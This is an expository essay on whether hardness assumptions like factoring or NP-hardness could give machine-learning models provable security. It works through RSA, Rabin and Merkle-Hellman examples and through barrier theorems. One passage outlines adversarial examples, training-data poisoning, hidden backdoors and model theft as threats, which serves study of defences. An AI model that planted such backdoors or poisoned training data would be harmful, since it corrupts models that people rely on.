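# Hard computational problems as a basis for machine-learning security

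## What does factoring do for cryptography, and what would a counterpart do for machine learning?

Modern cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with schemes that an attacker could break in principle, given enough computing time. Cryptographers accept this because breaking a good scheme would require solving a mathematical problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. The most famous of these problems is factoring, or splitting a whole number into the primes that multiply to give it. The claim that factoring has no efficient algorithm is a hardness assumption, which is precise and plausible but unproved.

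A machine-learning model is a program fitted to examples instead of written out as rules. Attackers can fool such a model with slightly altered inputs, corrupt it through its training data, or copy it by sending it queries. Most defences rest on tests against attacks that their designers already had in mind, and none rests on a problem comparable to factoring. It is an open question in cryptography and learning theory whether some hard problem could serve as that basis, so that fooling, corrupting or copying a model would require solving it. Factoring best illustrates what such a problem would have to do.

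### How hard factoring is

Multiplying 61 by 53 takes a few seconds on paper and gives 3233. Finding the two factors from 3233 takes longer. The obvious method, trying the primes in order, succeeds at the sixteenth, 53. RSA, the public-key cryptosystem that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman invented in 1977, now uses numbers of at least 2,048 bits, with two prime factors of about 1,024 bits each. More than 10^300 primes have that length, so trying them in order is infeasible.

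Better methods look for two squares that differ by a multiple of the target N. For 3233, 57² and 4² are such a pair, since 57² − 4² = 3249 − 16 = 3233. This gives the factors (57 − 4)(57 + 4) = 53 × 61. The pair is easy to find only because 53 and 61 are close together, which primes picked at random by a key generator almost never are. The number field sieve, for decades the fastest known classical method for large numbers, is a far more elaborate search for such pairs. Barak (2017), in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, gives its running time on an n-bit number as roughly exp(n^(1/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This subexponential running time makes it much faster than trial division but still much slower than a polynomial-time algorithm would be on large inputs.

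The largest number of this kind that anyone has publicly factored is less than half as long as a current key. A French and American team factored an 829-bit number in 2020 using 2,700 core-years of computation, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). In September 2026, two people factored larger numbers by running the sieve on graphics processors. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260 with about 4,900 GPU-days of work, which he valued at about $414,000. Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, then factored an 896-bit number with about 30 GPU-years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI*. AI coding tools helped both men with the software, and neither found a faster algorithm. Cook's *New RSA number factored* estimates that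 factoring a 2,048-bit key would take roughly 10^10 times the effort of factoring RSA-260.

Quantum computers are the better-understood threat. Peter Shor published a polynomial-time quantum factoring algorithm in 1994, and the practical question since then has been how big a machine it needs. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that 20 million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, reduced this to under a million qubits and under a week with the same hardware assumptions. Both estimates assume a flat grid where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, and a gate error rate of 0.1%. Later estimates are lower still, but part of the reduction comes from more favourable assumptions. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, need fewer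 than 100,000 qubits and about a month, using error-correcting codes that require longer-range wiring. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that this wiring is more demanding than designs that superconducting devices have yet to demonstrate.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, 22,593 qubits running for 3.14 days. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits, a superconducting design that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate assumes that this kind of error strikes each qubit about once a century, far less often than in any device so far. If it struck once an hour, the count would rise to about 45,000 qubits. None of these designs has been built, and Cook remarks that existing quantum computers cannot factor 21 without cheating.

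Barak sees no strong evidence that factoring is hard even for classical computers. He imagines a mathematician finding a fast algorithm in December 1977, after which public-key cryptography would have looked like an idea too good to be true. Late in November 2026, a rumour spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had repeated it in a blog comment, which he later struck out. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) found no announcement from either company, and added that the factoring results Google Research published on 25 November concern subexponential algorithms and do not break RSA. A paper that Anthropic released five days later did not concern RSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. As of early December, the assumption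 that factoring is hard still rests on the fact that many people have tried to refute it and nobody has published a refutation.

### What a reduction proves

RSA turns this difficulty into a cipher. The owner of a key publishes N = 3233 and an exponent, such as 17. Anyone can then encrypt the message 65 by computing 65^17 and taking the remainder on division by 3233, which is 2790. The owner decrypts it by raising 2790 to the power 2753 and taking the remainder again, which gives 65. The owner computes the private exponent 2753 from the factors, choosing it so that 17 × 2753 leaves remainder 1 on division by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1). Cryptographers call the primes a trapdoor, which is secret information created together with a hard problem instance that makes the instance easy for whoever holds it.

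Anyone who can factor the public modulus N can break RSA. Designers would also like to prove the converse, that anyone who can break their scheme can factor N. This requires a reduction, a procedure that turns any algorithm for solving one problem into an algorithm for solving another. Michael Rabin's 1979 scheme has a reduction short enough to work through by hand.

Rabin's function squares a number and keeps the remainder modulo N. Suppose N is 3233 and an attacker has a program that undoes this, returning some square root modulo 3233 of any remainder it receives. The attacker picks a number in secret, say 100, whose square leaves remainder 301, and feeds 301 to the program. Four numbers below 3233 have this square: 100, 1425, 1808 and 3133. Nothing about 301 shows which of them the attacker started from, so with probability one half the program returns 1425 or 1808. If it returns 1808,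 the attacker subtracts 100 to get 1708. Euclid's algorithm then finds, almost instantly, that the greatest common divisor of 1708 and 3233 is 61.

The argument does not depend on how the program works. If the program succeeds on only one input in a hundred, about two hundred tries are enough. Any efficient attack on the function, including ones nobody has thought of, can therefore be turned into an efficient factoring algorithm with a little extra arithmetic. This is what cryptographers mean when they say that security rests on factoring.

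The same trick fails for RSA. With a suitable exponent, each number has exactly one root, so the program would only return the attacker's own secret number. Nobody has proved by any other method that breaking RSA requires factoring. MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), a course by Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, lists both functions as candidates but uses the words "as hard to invert as factoring N" only for Rabin's.

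In 2026, researchers from San Diego and Nancy illustrated this gap by forging RSA signatures without factoring the key. They did so after sending a very large number of queries to a device that applies the private key to any number it receives. For a 1,024-bit key, the attack took about 2^65 operations, or 1,380 core-years, while factoring would take about 2^80 operations, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). Standard signature formats never expose this raw private-key operation, and the researchers consider the attack impractical against them. The result, which is still awaiting peer review, leaves open whether breaking RSA without such a device is as hard as factoring.

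Rabin's scheme breaks if its owner answers requests for square roots. Its security proof shows that any program that finds these roots can be used to factor the public key. An owner who answers the requests does the same job as that program, so the person asking can soon find the factors. A reduction protects only against the kind of attacker it describes, which here is one who can't get such answers. This limit matters for machine learning because a public prediction service answers nearly any query a customer sends.

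### Five requirements

Rabin's function is a candidate one-way function, easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. In Barak's definition, F is one-way if for every efficient randomised algorithm A, every constant c and all sufficiently large n,

$$\Pr\big[F(A(F(r))) = F(r)\big] < n^{-c},$$

where r is a random string of n bits. The number n is the security parameter, the size setting that a designer raises to make an attack costlier.

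Because of the word "random", this definition requires average-case hardness, not just worst-case hardness. Worst-case hardness means that every efficient algorithm fails on at least some instances, which might be so rare that no user ever meets one. Average-case hardness means that every efficient algorithm fails on most instances drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because a key generator draws keys at random and every user has to be safe. The difficulty of factoring depends heavily on the distribution. Half of all whole numbers are even, so 2 is a factor, and 3233 was easy to factor because its factors were close together. Products of two large random primes appear to be hard to factor, though no known reduction shows that an algorithm for most of them would yield one for all.

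From this one can read off what a problem has to offer before anyone can build on it.

1. Hard instances can be generated quickly. For RSA, software draws random 1,024-bit numbers until it has two primes. About one number in 700 is prime at that size, and fast tests recognise them.
2. The instances are hard on average, over the distribution that the generator actually uses.
3. The maker of an instance can keep a trapdoor. Some uses manage without one: Barak points out that one-way functions alone are enough for private-key encryption and digital signatures. Public-key encryption, as far as anyone knows, needs more structure.
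4. Difficulty grows with a security parameter, and grows much faster for the attacker than for the honest user. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes decryption about eight times slower with ordinary arithmetic. It raises the estimated cost of factoring from 2^80 to 2^112 operations, by the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, which is a factor of about four billion.
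5. The problem has survived long public attack. People have been trying to break RSA since 1977, and from 1991 the RSA Factoring Challenges gave them published targets.

The last of these is a social fact that no theorem can establish, and it is where a new problem is at the greatest disadvantage. Factoring meets every condition on the list only as long as large quantum computers do not exist, which is why learning with errors (LWE), a problem about noisy linear equations, is replacing it in new systems.

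### What a hard problem would have to rule out

Learning theory has its own definition of success, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984 under the name of PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Goldwasser, in *Cryptography & Machine Learning*, a 2018 lecture to cryptographers, sets it out as follows. An unknown rule c assigns a label to each input, and inputs come from an unknown distribution D. The learner sees random examples (x, c(x)) and must output a hypothesis h, its own version of the rule. The error of h is the probability that it disagrees with c on a fresh input from D,

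$$\mathrm{err}(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[h(x) \neq c(x)\big].$$

The learner succeeds if the probability that its error exceeds ε is less than δ, where ε and δ are both small. It must run in time polynomial in the size of the inputs and the size of the rule and, in the usual version, in 1/ε and 1/δ.

This guarantee is average-case and doesn't account for an adversary. A classifier with 1% error on photographs meets the definition for ε = 0.01, even if someone can easily find the photographs in that 1% or build new ones that D would hardly ever produce. A security guarantee would have to cover those inputs too.

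Researchers have concentrated on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model mislabels them. An attacker starts from an image that the model classifies correctly and searches for a slightly different one that the model gets wrong, although a person would see no difference. A hard problem would have to rule out any efficient algorithm for this search. Adversarial examples could still exist, just as the factors of an RSA key exist but the key is safe because nobody can find them. Safety from attackers with limited computing time is called computational robustness, and it is a weaker and perhaps more attainable goal than eliminating adversarial examples.

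Attacks on training differ in that the attacker acts before the model exists. An attacker who contributes part of the training data chooses it so that the finished model errs where the attacker wants and behaves well elsewhere. Security based on a hard problem would require that no efficient algorithm can find examples that pass the trainer's checks and still cause those errors. An attacker who runs the whole training process could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a secret input pattern. A defender would then want it to be infeasible to plant a backdoor, or at least to hide one.

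A thief can copy a model by sending it queries and fitting a new model to the answers. To prevent this, the model's input-output behaviour must be hard to learn from queries. Cryptography can provide functions that are hard to learn. In the 1980s, Michael Kearns and Valiant used RSA to construct rules that no efficient learner can PAC-learn if RSA is secure, and Goldwasser sums up the relation in her slides as "Bliss for Crypto is a Nightmare for ML". But the model's owner has to learn the function too, and a thief who can gather the same kind of data can run the same training algorithm. So the owner needs some advantage that queries and public data do not convey, like the trapdoor in RSA.

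All of the goals share a version of this difficulty. A cipher's designer can choose a problem as artificial as she likes, but a classifier has to answer a question about the world quickly and correctly for every honest user, so the classification task itself cannot be the hard problem. Instead, it has to be hard to find the model's mistakes or to reconstruct its internals. An attacker who has a copy of the model also has any trapdoor stored in its weights. The MIT lectures present Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure when everything but the key is public, as good for machine learning too. For most models, though, it is not obvious what would count as the key.

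### Goldwasser's formulation

In the 2018 lecture, Goldwasser told cryptographers that the "Holy Grail" was to "build ML models where 'misclassification' requires learning a 'cryptographically-hard' task". She listed this among the challenges that cryptography could help with but was not yet addressing. She also compared the state of adversarial machine learning to the early days of side-channel attacks, which extract keys from a device's timing or power use.

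A cryptographer would read the line as a call for a reduction like Rabin's, in which any efficient algorithm for finding inputs that the model misclassifies could be used to solve the hard task. Rabin's proof worked because the attacker could make up a challenge, 301, that was indistinguishable from any other input to the root-finding program. A reduction for machine learning would have to disguise an instance of the hard problem as a model and an input that an adversarial-example finder would process as normal. Creating the disguise takes one multiplication for numbers, but it is not clear how to begin for a classifier of street scenes.

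Goldwasser said that the goal would require fine-grained cryptographic hardness, which distinguishes, say, quadratic from cubic running time instead of only polynomial from everything slower. This differs from the definition of a one-way function above, in which every polynomial-time attacker must fail. It also suggests that she did not expect machine-learning models to have the enormous gap between the user's work and the attacker's that RSA has.

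Eight years later the search continued. In the opening lecture of the MIT course, on 3 February 2026, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan presented cryptography as a recipe: define the task, model the adversary, define what a secure solution is, build one, and prove that it is secure if a stated assumption holds. They proposed applying this recipe to trust in machine learning, but warned students to expect differences and listed "New Hard Problems" among the things to think about afresh. One reason, visible on the same slide, is that cryptography computes over finite fields, where a single wrong digit ruins the result, while machine learning computes over the real numbers, where small errors usually have little effect. Problems that are hard over finite fields can be easy over the reals. The standard example is solving noisy linear equations. Barak notes that least squares can handle the noise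 over the reals, but that no comparable method exists modulo a number q.

### Encryption around a model

Machine learning already uses cryptography in another way, which is easy to confuse with having its own counterpart to factoring. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it cannot read. Secure multi-party computation lets a hospital and a company run the company's model on the hospital's records without revealing the records to the company or the model to the hospital. Goldwasser's lecture surveys systems that apply these techniques to neural networks, including CryptoNets and Gazelle. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a trainer followed an agreed procedure, without revealing the data. The security of all these methods depends on hardness assumptions.

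Homomorphic encryption and proofs of correct execution protect the data or the computation. If a network labels a doctored stop sign as a speed limit, the same network under homomorphic encryption produces the same wrong label in encrypted form, and the client decrypts it. A proof of correct execution would certify that the network did output "speed limit". Similarly, according to the MIT slides, a proof that a model was trained on the stated data with the stated algorithm does not imply that the model is accurate or robust. An attacker looking for adversarial examples does not need to break the encryption or the proof, because the mistakes are in the function that both preserve.

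## Why does NP-hardness not give usable security?

Complexity theorists have thousands of problems with better credentials than factoring. These are the NP-hard problems, and some of them are about neural networks.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. Such an assignment proves the "yes", and a computer can check it by substituting the values into the formula. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so that an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that efficient algorithms can answer, and P ≠ NP is the conjecture that NP-complete problems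 have no efficient algorithms.

Factoring is probably not NP-complete. A list of N's prime factors proves whether N has a factor below a given bound, so this yes-or-no version of factoring is in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems where both yes and no answers have short proofs. If any problem in that class were NP-complete, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, which few theorists believe. Basing security on an NP-complete problem would therefore be an improvement, since an attacker would have to refute P ≠ NP rather than just find a fast way to factor.

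### Hard problems about neural networks

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with three nodes is NP-complete. Two of the nodes read the inputs and the third combines their outputs. Each node outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The task is to decide whether any weights and thresholds fit a given list of labelled examples.

With noisy labels, even a single node can be hard to train. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) considered examples whose labels agree 99% of the time with a simple rule that answers "yes" when certain inputs all have the right values. They proved that finding a node that gets even 51% of these examples right is NP-hard.

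Questions about a finished network can be NP-complete too. Guy Katz and colleagues showed this in 2017 for networks of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Their problem was to verify properties such as "whenever the inputs lie in these ranges, this output stays below that one". Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, extended the result to adversarial examples. Given a network f, an input x and a distance ε, they asked whether

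$$\exists x' \;\text{ with }\; \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; f(x') \neq f(x).$$

This is NP-complete because ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "x or not-y or z" then has the value 1 − ReLU(y − x − z), which is 0 only when x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0. One more ReLU can check that all the clauses have the value 1. An attacker who starts from an assignment that fails, and who may change each input by up to 1, can reach every other assignment. Changing the network's answer then means finding one that satisfies the formula. (Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 need some extra care.)

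This looks like the theorem Goldwasser was hoping for, since any efficient algorithm that could fool every foolable ReLU network would solve SAT.

### Why training and attacks succeed anyway

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out an efficient attack that works on every network, but many networks could still be easy to attack. The reduction turns formulas into networks, so it shows that networks built from hard formulas are hard to attack. It doesn't show that a network trained on photographs resembles one of these. Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks "without considering how likely they are to arise in natural settings".

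Attackers of real networks mostly use gradients. They compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. This isn't guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists, but it usually does. Marro and Lombardi measured how close such heuristics come to the optimum by running a pool of seven on about 2,250 images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10. They then used an exact solver to find the nearest adversarial example to each image. On average, the best heuristic result was only 2 to 5% farther from the image than the nearest one. A fast version of the pool did about as well in eight hours on a single desktop computer.

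The networks were small, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, because the exact solver is much slower on larger ones. The comparison also excludes the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR10 cases in which the solver didn't establish the optimum. Any hard instances may well be among those. Still, an attacker needs only some adversarial example within the permitted distance, not necessarily the nearest one.

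Blum and Rivest's theorem also doesn't rule out practical training because it is about fitting the examples exactly with a fixed, tiny network, and practical training requires neither. Relaxing the form of the answer can make a hard learning problem easy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Pitt and Valiant. Learning a threshold rule whose weights are all 0 or 1 is easy if the learner may output a rule with arbitrary weights, but hard if it must output a rule of the original kind, unless NP-complete problems have efficient randomised algorithms. Learning theorists call the restricted version proper learning and the unrestricted one improper learning. A security argument needs hardness for improper learners, since a thief doesn't care what form the stolen copy takes.

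None of this explains why gradient descent works so well on large networks. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) lists this among the organising questions of deep learning theory and warns that existing answers depend on their assumptions. For example, a theorem about extremely wide networks may explain why training converges without explaining how the network learns useful features.

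### A cipher built on an NP-complete problem

Cryptographers learned the difference between hard problems and hard instances early on. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a public-key cryptosystem based on subset-sum, the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Subset-sum is NP-complete in general, but it is easy if each number is larger than the sum of all those before it, as in 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. The solution can then be found by starting with the largest number and taking each one that fits in the remaining total. For a total of 23, 30 is too big, 14 and 7 fit and leave 2, 3 is too big, and 2 completes the sum.

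The owner of a key disguises such an easy list. She picks a modulus larger than the list's total, say 61, and a multiplier, say 17. She then multiplies each number by 17 and replaces it with the remainder after dividing by 61. This gives the public list 34, 51, 58, 55, 22, which has no visible order. To encrypt the bits 10110, a sender adds the first, third and fourth numbers and transmits the sum, 147. The owner multiplies 147 by 18, which undoes multiplication by 17 modulo 61. The result is 2646, which leaves remainder 23. She then solves the easy problem for 23 and recovers 10110. Anyone else apparently faces a general subset-sum problem. The actual proposal used about a hundred numbers of roughly 200 bits each.

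Adi Shamir broke the scheme in 1982 without solving general subset-sum. For each public number b, with w the private number behind it, 18b = 61k + w for some whole number k. Dividing by 61b gives

$$\frac{18}{61} - \frac{k}{b} = \frac{w}{61\,b}.$$

The first few private numbers are small compared with the modulus, so their fractions k/b all lie just below 18/61, which is 0.2951. The first three are 10/34 = 0.2941, 15/51 = 0.2941 and 17/58 = 0.2931. At realistic sizes, four such fractions would almost never lie so close together if the public numbers were random. The attacker doesn't know the k's, but finding a cluster like this is an integer programming problem with only a few unknowns, which an algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra solves in polynomial time.

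The attacker doesn't need the owner's exact key either. Any fraction between 5/17 and 13/44, such as 23/78, works here. Multiplying the public list by 23 modulo 78 gives 2, 3, 8, 17, 38, which is another easy list. The ciphertext 147 becomes 27, which is 17 + 8 + 2, so the message is again 10110.

Subset-sum remained NP-complete after the Merkle-Hellman cryptosystem was broken in 1982. But Merkle and Hellman's key generator produced only disguised easy lists, and NP-completeness does not imply that those are hard. In 1979, Gilles Brassard pointed out a more general reason to doubt that breaking public-key encryption can be NP-hard. If every ciphertext has exactly one decryption, the message itself proves whether its first bit is 0 or 1. Breaking the cipher then belongs to NP ∩ coNP, like factoring. Bogdanov and Trevisan note in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2005)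 that this argument needs assumptions about how the scheme generates keys and encrypts. Later work tried to remove some of these assumptions.

### What the barrier theorems exclude

Private-key cryptography needs only one-way functions, but even these must be hard to invert on random inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan give a function that is NP-hard to invert in the worst case but easy to invert on almost all random inputs. It takes a formula and an assignment, and outputs the formula and one bit indicating whether the assignment satisfies it. Inverting it on every output would mean finding a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula. But a random assignment satisfies a formula of 100 random three-variable clauses only about once in 600,000 tries, so the bit almost always indicates "not satisfied". The attacker can then answer with any assignment that violates the first clause.

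A better construction would have to turn worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 survey described five worlds we might live in, and nobody has ruled out any of them. In Algorithmica, NP is easy even in the worst case. In Heuristica, NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average. In Pessiland, it is hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist. Minicrypt has one-way functions but no public-key encryption, and Cryptomania has both. Even after a proof of P ≠ NP, we would still have to rule out Heuristica, Pessiland and Minicrypt to establish that public-key cryptography is possible.

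The obvious way to rule out Heuristica is a reduction from SAT to some problem on random instances. Rabin's proof is a reduction of this general type, and it is non-adaptive, meaning that the attacker could prepare all the questions for the root-finding program before seeing any answer. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that no non-adaptive reduction of this type can start from an NP-complete problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes that starts with P and NP and allows increasing alternation between "there is" and "for all". A collapse would mean that beyond some level further alternation adds nothing, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

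The core of the proof is a 1993 argument by Feigenbaum and Fortnow. Suppose SAT had such a reduction, with all of its questions drawn from one fixed distribution. A verifier could then use an untrusted prover to check that a formula is unsatisfiable. She runs the reduction many times with fresh randomness and sends the prover all the questions in one batch. He must give a short proof for every "yes", so he can cheat only by changing a "yes" to a "no". He can't do this often, because the verifier knows what fraction of random questions should get a "yes". His lies are too few to spoil every run, so she can trust the result if every run outputs "unsatisfiable". Unsatisfiable formulas would then have short proofs, given a little fixed advice for each formula length, and the hierarchy would collapse. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the argument to questions with any distribution, and to reductions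 that invert a one-way function or break a public-key cryptosystem.

Hardness of learning runs into a similar barrier. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, asked whether P ≠ NP could imply that no efficient improper learner can PAC-learn all small circuits. They showed that several kinds of reduction from an NP-complete problem would collapse the hierarchy:

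- Karp reductions, which turn a formula into a source of labelled examples that some small circuit fits exactly if and only if the formula is satisfiable. As far as they knew, every earlier NP-hardness result for proper learning used one of these.
- Truth-table reductions, which ask a whole batch of such questions at once and combine the answers.
- Non-adaptive reductions that also use the learner's hypotheses, but only by running them as black boxes on inputs chosen in advance.

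Applebaum and colleagues don't rule out reductions that query the learner in a constant number of adaptive rounds, but they show that one would turn any problem in NP that is hard on average into a one-way function. That would eliminate Pessiland, so finding such a reduction should be about as difficult as a major breakthrough in cryptography. They also couldn't rule out fully adaptive reductions. Their results extend to agnostic learning, where the labels needn't fit any rule exactly.

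The theorem on average-case hardness does not rule out every reduction. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* notes that a reduction might still succeed by choosing later questions based on earlier answers, or by using the average-case algorithm's code as well as its outputs. The known reductions from worst-case lattice problems are adaptive and do give average-case hardness, but for problems that are not believed to be NP-hard.

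Hirahara (2019), in *Non-black-box Worst-case to Average-case Reductions within NP*, gave the first worst-case to average-case reduction that uses the average-case algorithm's code and starts from a problem that is probably outside coNP. The problem is to estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. Hirahara showed that an efficient algorithm that recognises compressible strings on average could be used to compress every string almost optimally. Each string's compressed form is a program that contains the average-case algorithm's code, so the proof works only if that algorithm is efficient. Bogdanov and Trevisan's barrier doesn't apply here because it covers only reductions that would work with any algorithm, however slow.

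Eliminating Heuristica this way would also require a proof that the estimation problem is NP-hard, which was open in 2019. Theorists have since proved NP-hardness for variants in which part of the string is unspecified. *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (Hirahara, 2021) instead starts from a stronger assumption, that some NP problems with at most one proof per instance need roughly exponential time, and shows that NP is then hard on average. This still doesn't give a one-way function, because a problem can be hard on random instances even if there is no way to generate those instances along with their solutions.

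Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma showed in 2007 that if P ≠ NP, then for every efficient algorithm that tries to solve SAT, one can efficiently sample formulas on which it often fails. But the distribution of these formulas depends on the algorithm's code, and a designer has to publish a system before seeing the attacker's program.

### Making the attacker's problem harder than the defender's

Some researchers have tried to get something useful out of worst-case complexity without crossing these barriers. Marro and Lombardi compare two worst-case problems. Attacking a network means finding one bad input. Making it robust at a given point x means finding parameters θ for which no bad input exists:

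$$\exists \theta \;\; \forall x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon : \quad f_\theta(x') = f_\theta(x).$$

The extra "for all" puts robust training in Σ₂ᴾ, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is complete for that class. Robust training is therefore strictly harder than attacking in the worst case, unless the hierarchy collapses. They suggest that this is why researchers keep breaking new defences.

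I find this explanation weaker than the theorem.

The definition of robustness doesn't require accuracy, so a network whose weights can all be set to zero can satisfy it by giving every input the same label. The hard cases in the proof are networks whose adjustable parameters act like variables in a formula. The theorem doesn't show that such cases arise in ordinary training, and gradient-based training, like a gradient-based attack, doesn't have to solve the worst case.

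Marro and Lombardi also propose a defence, Counter-Attack, that reverses the asymmetry. Before answering, the defended model runs an attack on its own input, searching within distance ε for an input that gets a different label. If it finds one, it flags the original input as unsafe. Otherwise it returns its usual label. If an attacker moves x to an x′ within ε that gets a different label, the check flags x′ because x is within ε of it. To get past the check, the attacker has to go farther than ε and find an input whose whole ε-neighbourhood gets the same wrong label. That is again a "there is … for all" problem and is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, while the defender's check is only NP-hard.

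Cryptography needs the honest user's work to be easy, but this defence requires the honest user to solve an NP-hard problem for every input. A fast heuristic can replace the exact check, but then an adversarial example gets through whenever the heuristic misses the nearby input with the other label. The attacker's problem isn't guaranteed to be hard in practice either, because Σ₂ᴾ-completeness, like NP-hardness, is a worst-case property and gives no method for generating networks that are hard to attack. Marro and Lombardi expect the defence to be easy to fool in practice when the attacker may change the input by much more than ε. The defence also flags honest inputs that lie near a boundary between labels, and on a model with no robustness it would flag every input.

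### A limit on learning from few examples

Blanc and colleagues obtained a hardness result for improper learning from NP-hardness itself, by limiting the number of examples as well as the running time. For each formula φ with n variables, they define a function that hides a solution of φ. Its input is a formula and a position i. If the formula is φ, the function outputs the i-th bit of an encoding of φ's first satisfying assignment, and otherwise it outputs 0. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so anyone who has most of the bits can recover the assignment.

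With unlimited time, a learner needs very few examples. One example that contains φ identifies the formula, and the learner can then find the solution by brute force. With a number of examples proportional to n, learning is also fast, because the examples reveal most of the encoded solution. But a learner that was fast and needed only a few examples could be used to solve SAT quickly. Suppose it needs 20 examples. To solve φ, someone can pick 20 random positions and try all 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of labelling them. One labelling is correct, and from it the learner produces a good approximation of the encoded solution, which the code's decoder turns into a satisfying assignment. With 1,000 examples, there would be far too many labellings to try.

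If NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithms, no efficient learner can succeed with a number of examples proportional to log n. If SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, then even a small enough constant times n examples are too few. These results don't contradict the barrier of Applebaum and colleagues, because the reduction works only for learners that use a limited number of examples.

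The same limit makes the result useless against a thief who can keep sending queries. Blanc and colleagues can raise the number of examples needed to any polynomial, under correspondingly stronger assumptions, but the circuit that computes the function may grow at the same rate. The thief's work then grows only about as fast as the model, whereas in RSA the attacker's work grows much faster than the user's.

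Even with a cap on the number of queries, the model's owner would need a hard formula whose solution she already knows. The theorem guarantees that some formulas are hard, but not that anyone can find them. Barak shows that a generator of hard instances with known solutions is enough to build a one-way function. Someone with such a generator could base security on that function instead of on NP-hardness.

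## How have learning theorists searched for a standard hardness assumption?

If security has to start from a one-way function, it is easiest to use one that cryptographers already trust. Kearns and Valiant did this with RSA in the late 1980s. Most hardness results for learning since then have either copied their argument or tried to overcome its limits.

### Learning to decrypt

The RSA key from earlier has modulus 3233 and public exponent 17, so anyone can encrypt 65 to get 2790. In binary, 65 ends in 1, so the pair (2790, 1) is a labelled example of the rule "decrypt this number and report the last bit of the result". Encrypting 100 gives (1773, 0), and encrypting 3 gives (1211, 1). Making these examples requires no decryption because the plaintext is chosen first. But the rule has a short, fast program, which uses the private exponent to decrypt.

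An eavesdropper who has intercepted a ciphertext could therefore generate thousands of examples at home, run a learning algorithm on them, and apply the resulting hypothesis to the ciphertext. The homemade examples have the right distribution, as Sharan and Mukherjee (2021), in *Representation Independent Hardness of Learning*, point out. Encryption pairs messages and ciphertexts one to one, so encrypting random messages gives the same mix of pairs as decrypting random ciphertexts. They use exponent 3 instead of 17. For that exponent, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) takes two primes that each leave remainder 2 on division by 3, which gives every number exactly one cube root. (61 leaves remainder 1, so exponent 3 would fail here.)

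Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Schnorr proved in the 1980s that anyone who can predict the last bit of RSA plaintexts noticeably better than by flipping a coin can recover whole plaintexts. A learner that predicts this bit with 51% accuracy would therefore break RSA.

The argument works for any polynomial-time hypothesis, because the eavesdropper only needs to run the hypothesis on a ciphertext. It could be a neural network, a decision tree or a program that uses undiscovered number theory. The result therefore covers improper learners, which most NP-hardness proofs about learning do not. In a passage that Blanc and colleagues quote, Kearns and Valiant considered the learnability of a class unresolved in practice until someone found either an efficient algorithm or a hardness proof of this kind.

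The difficulty is entirely computational. Sharan and Mukherjee note that a learner with unlimited time can learn the rule from a number of examples proportional to the length of the key.

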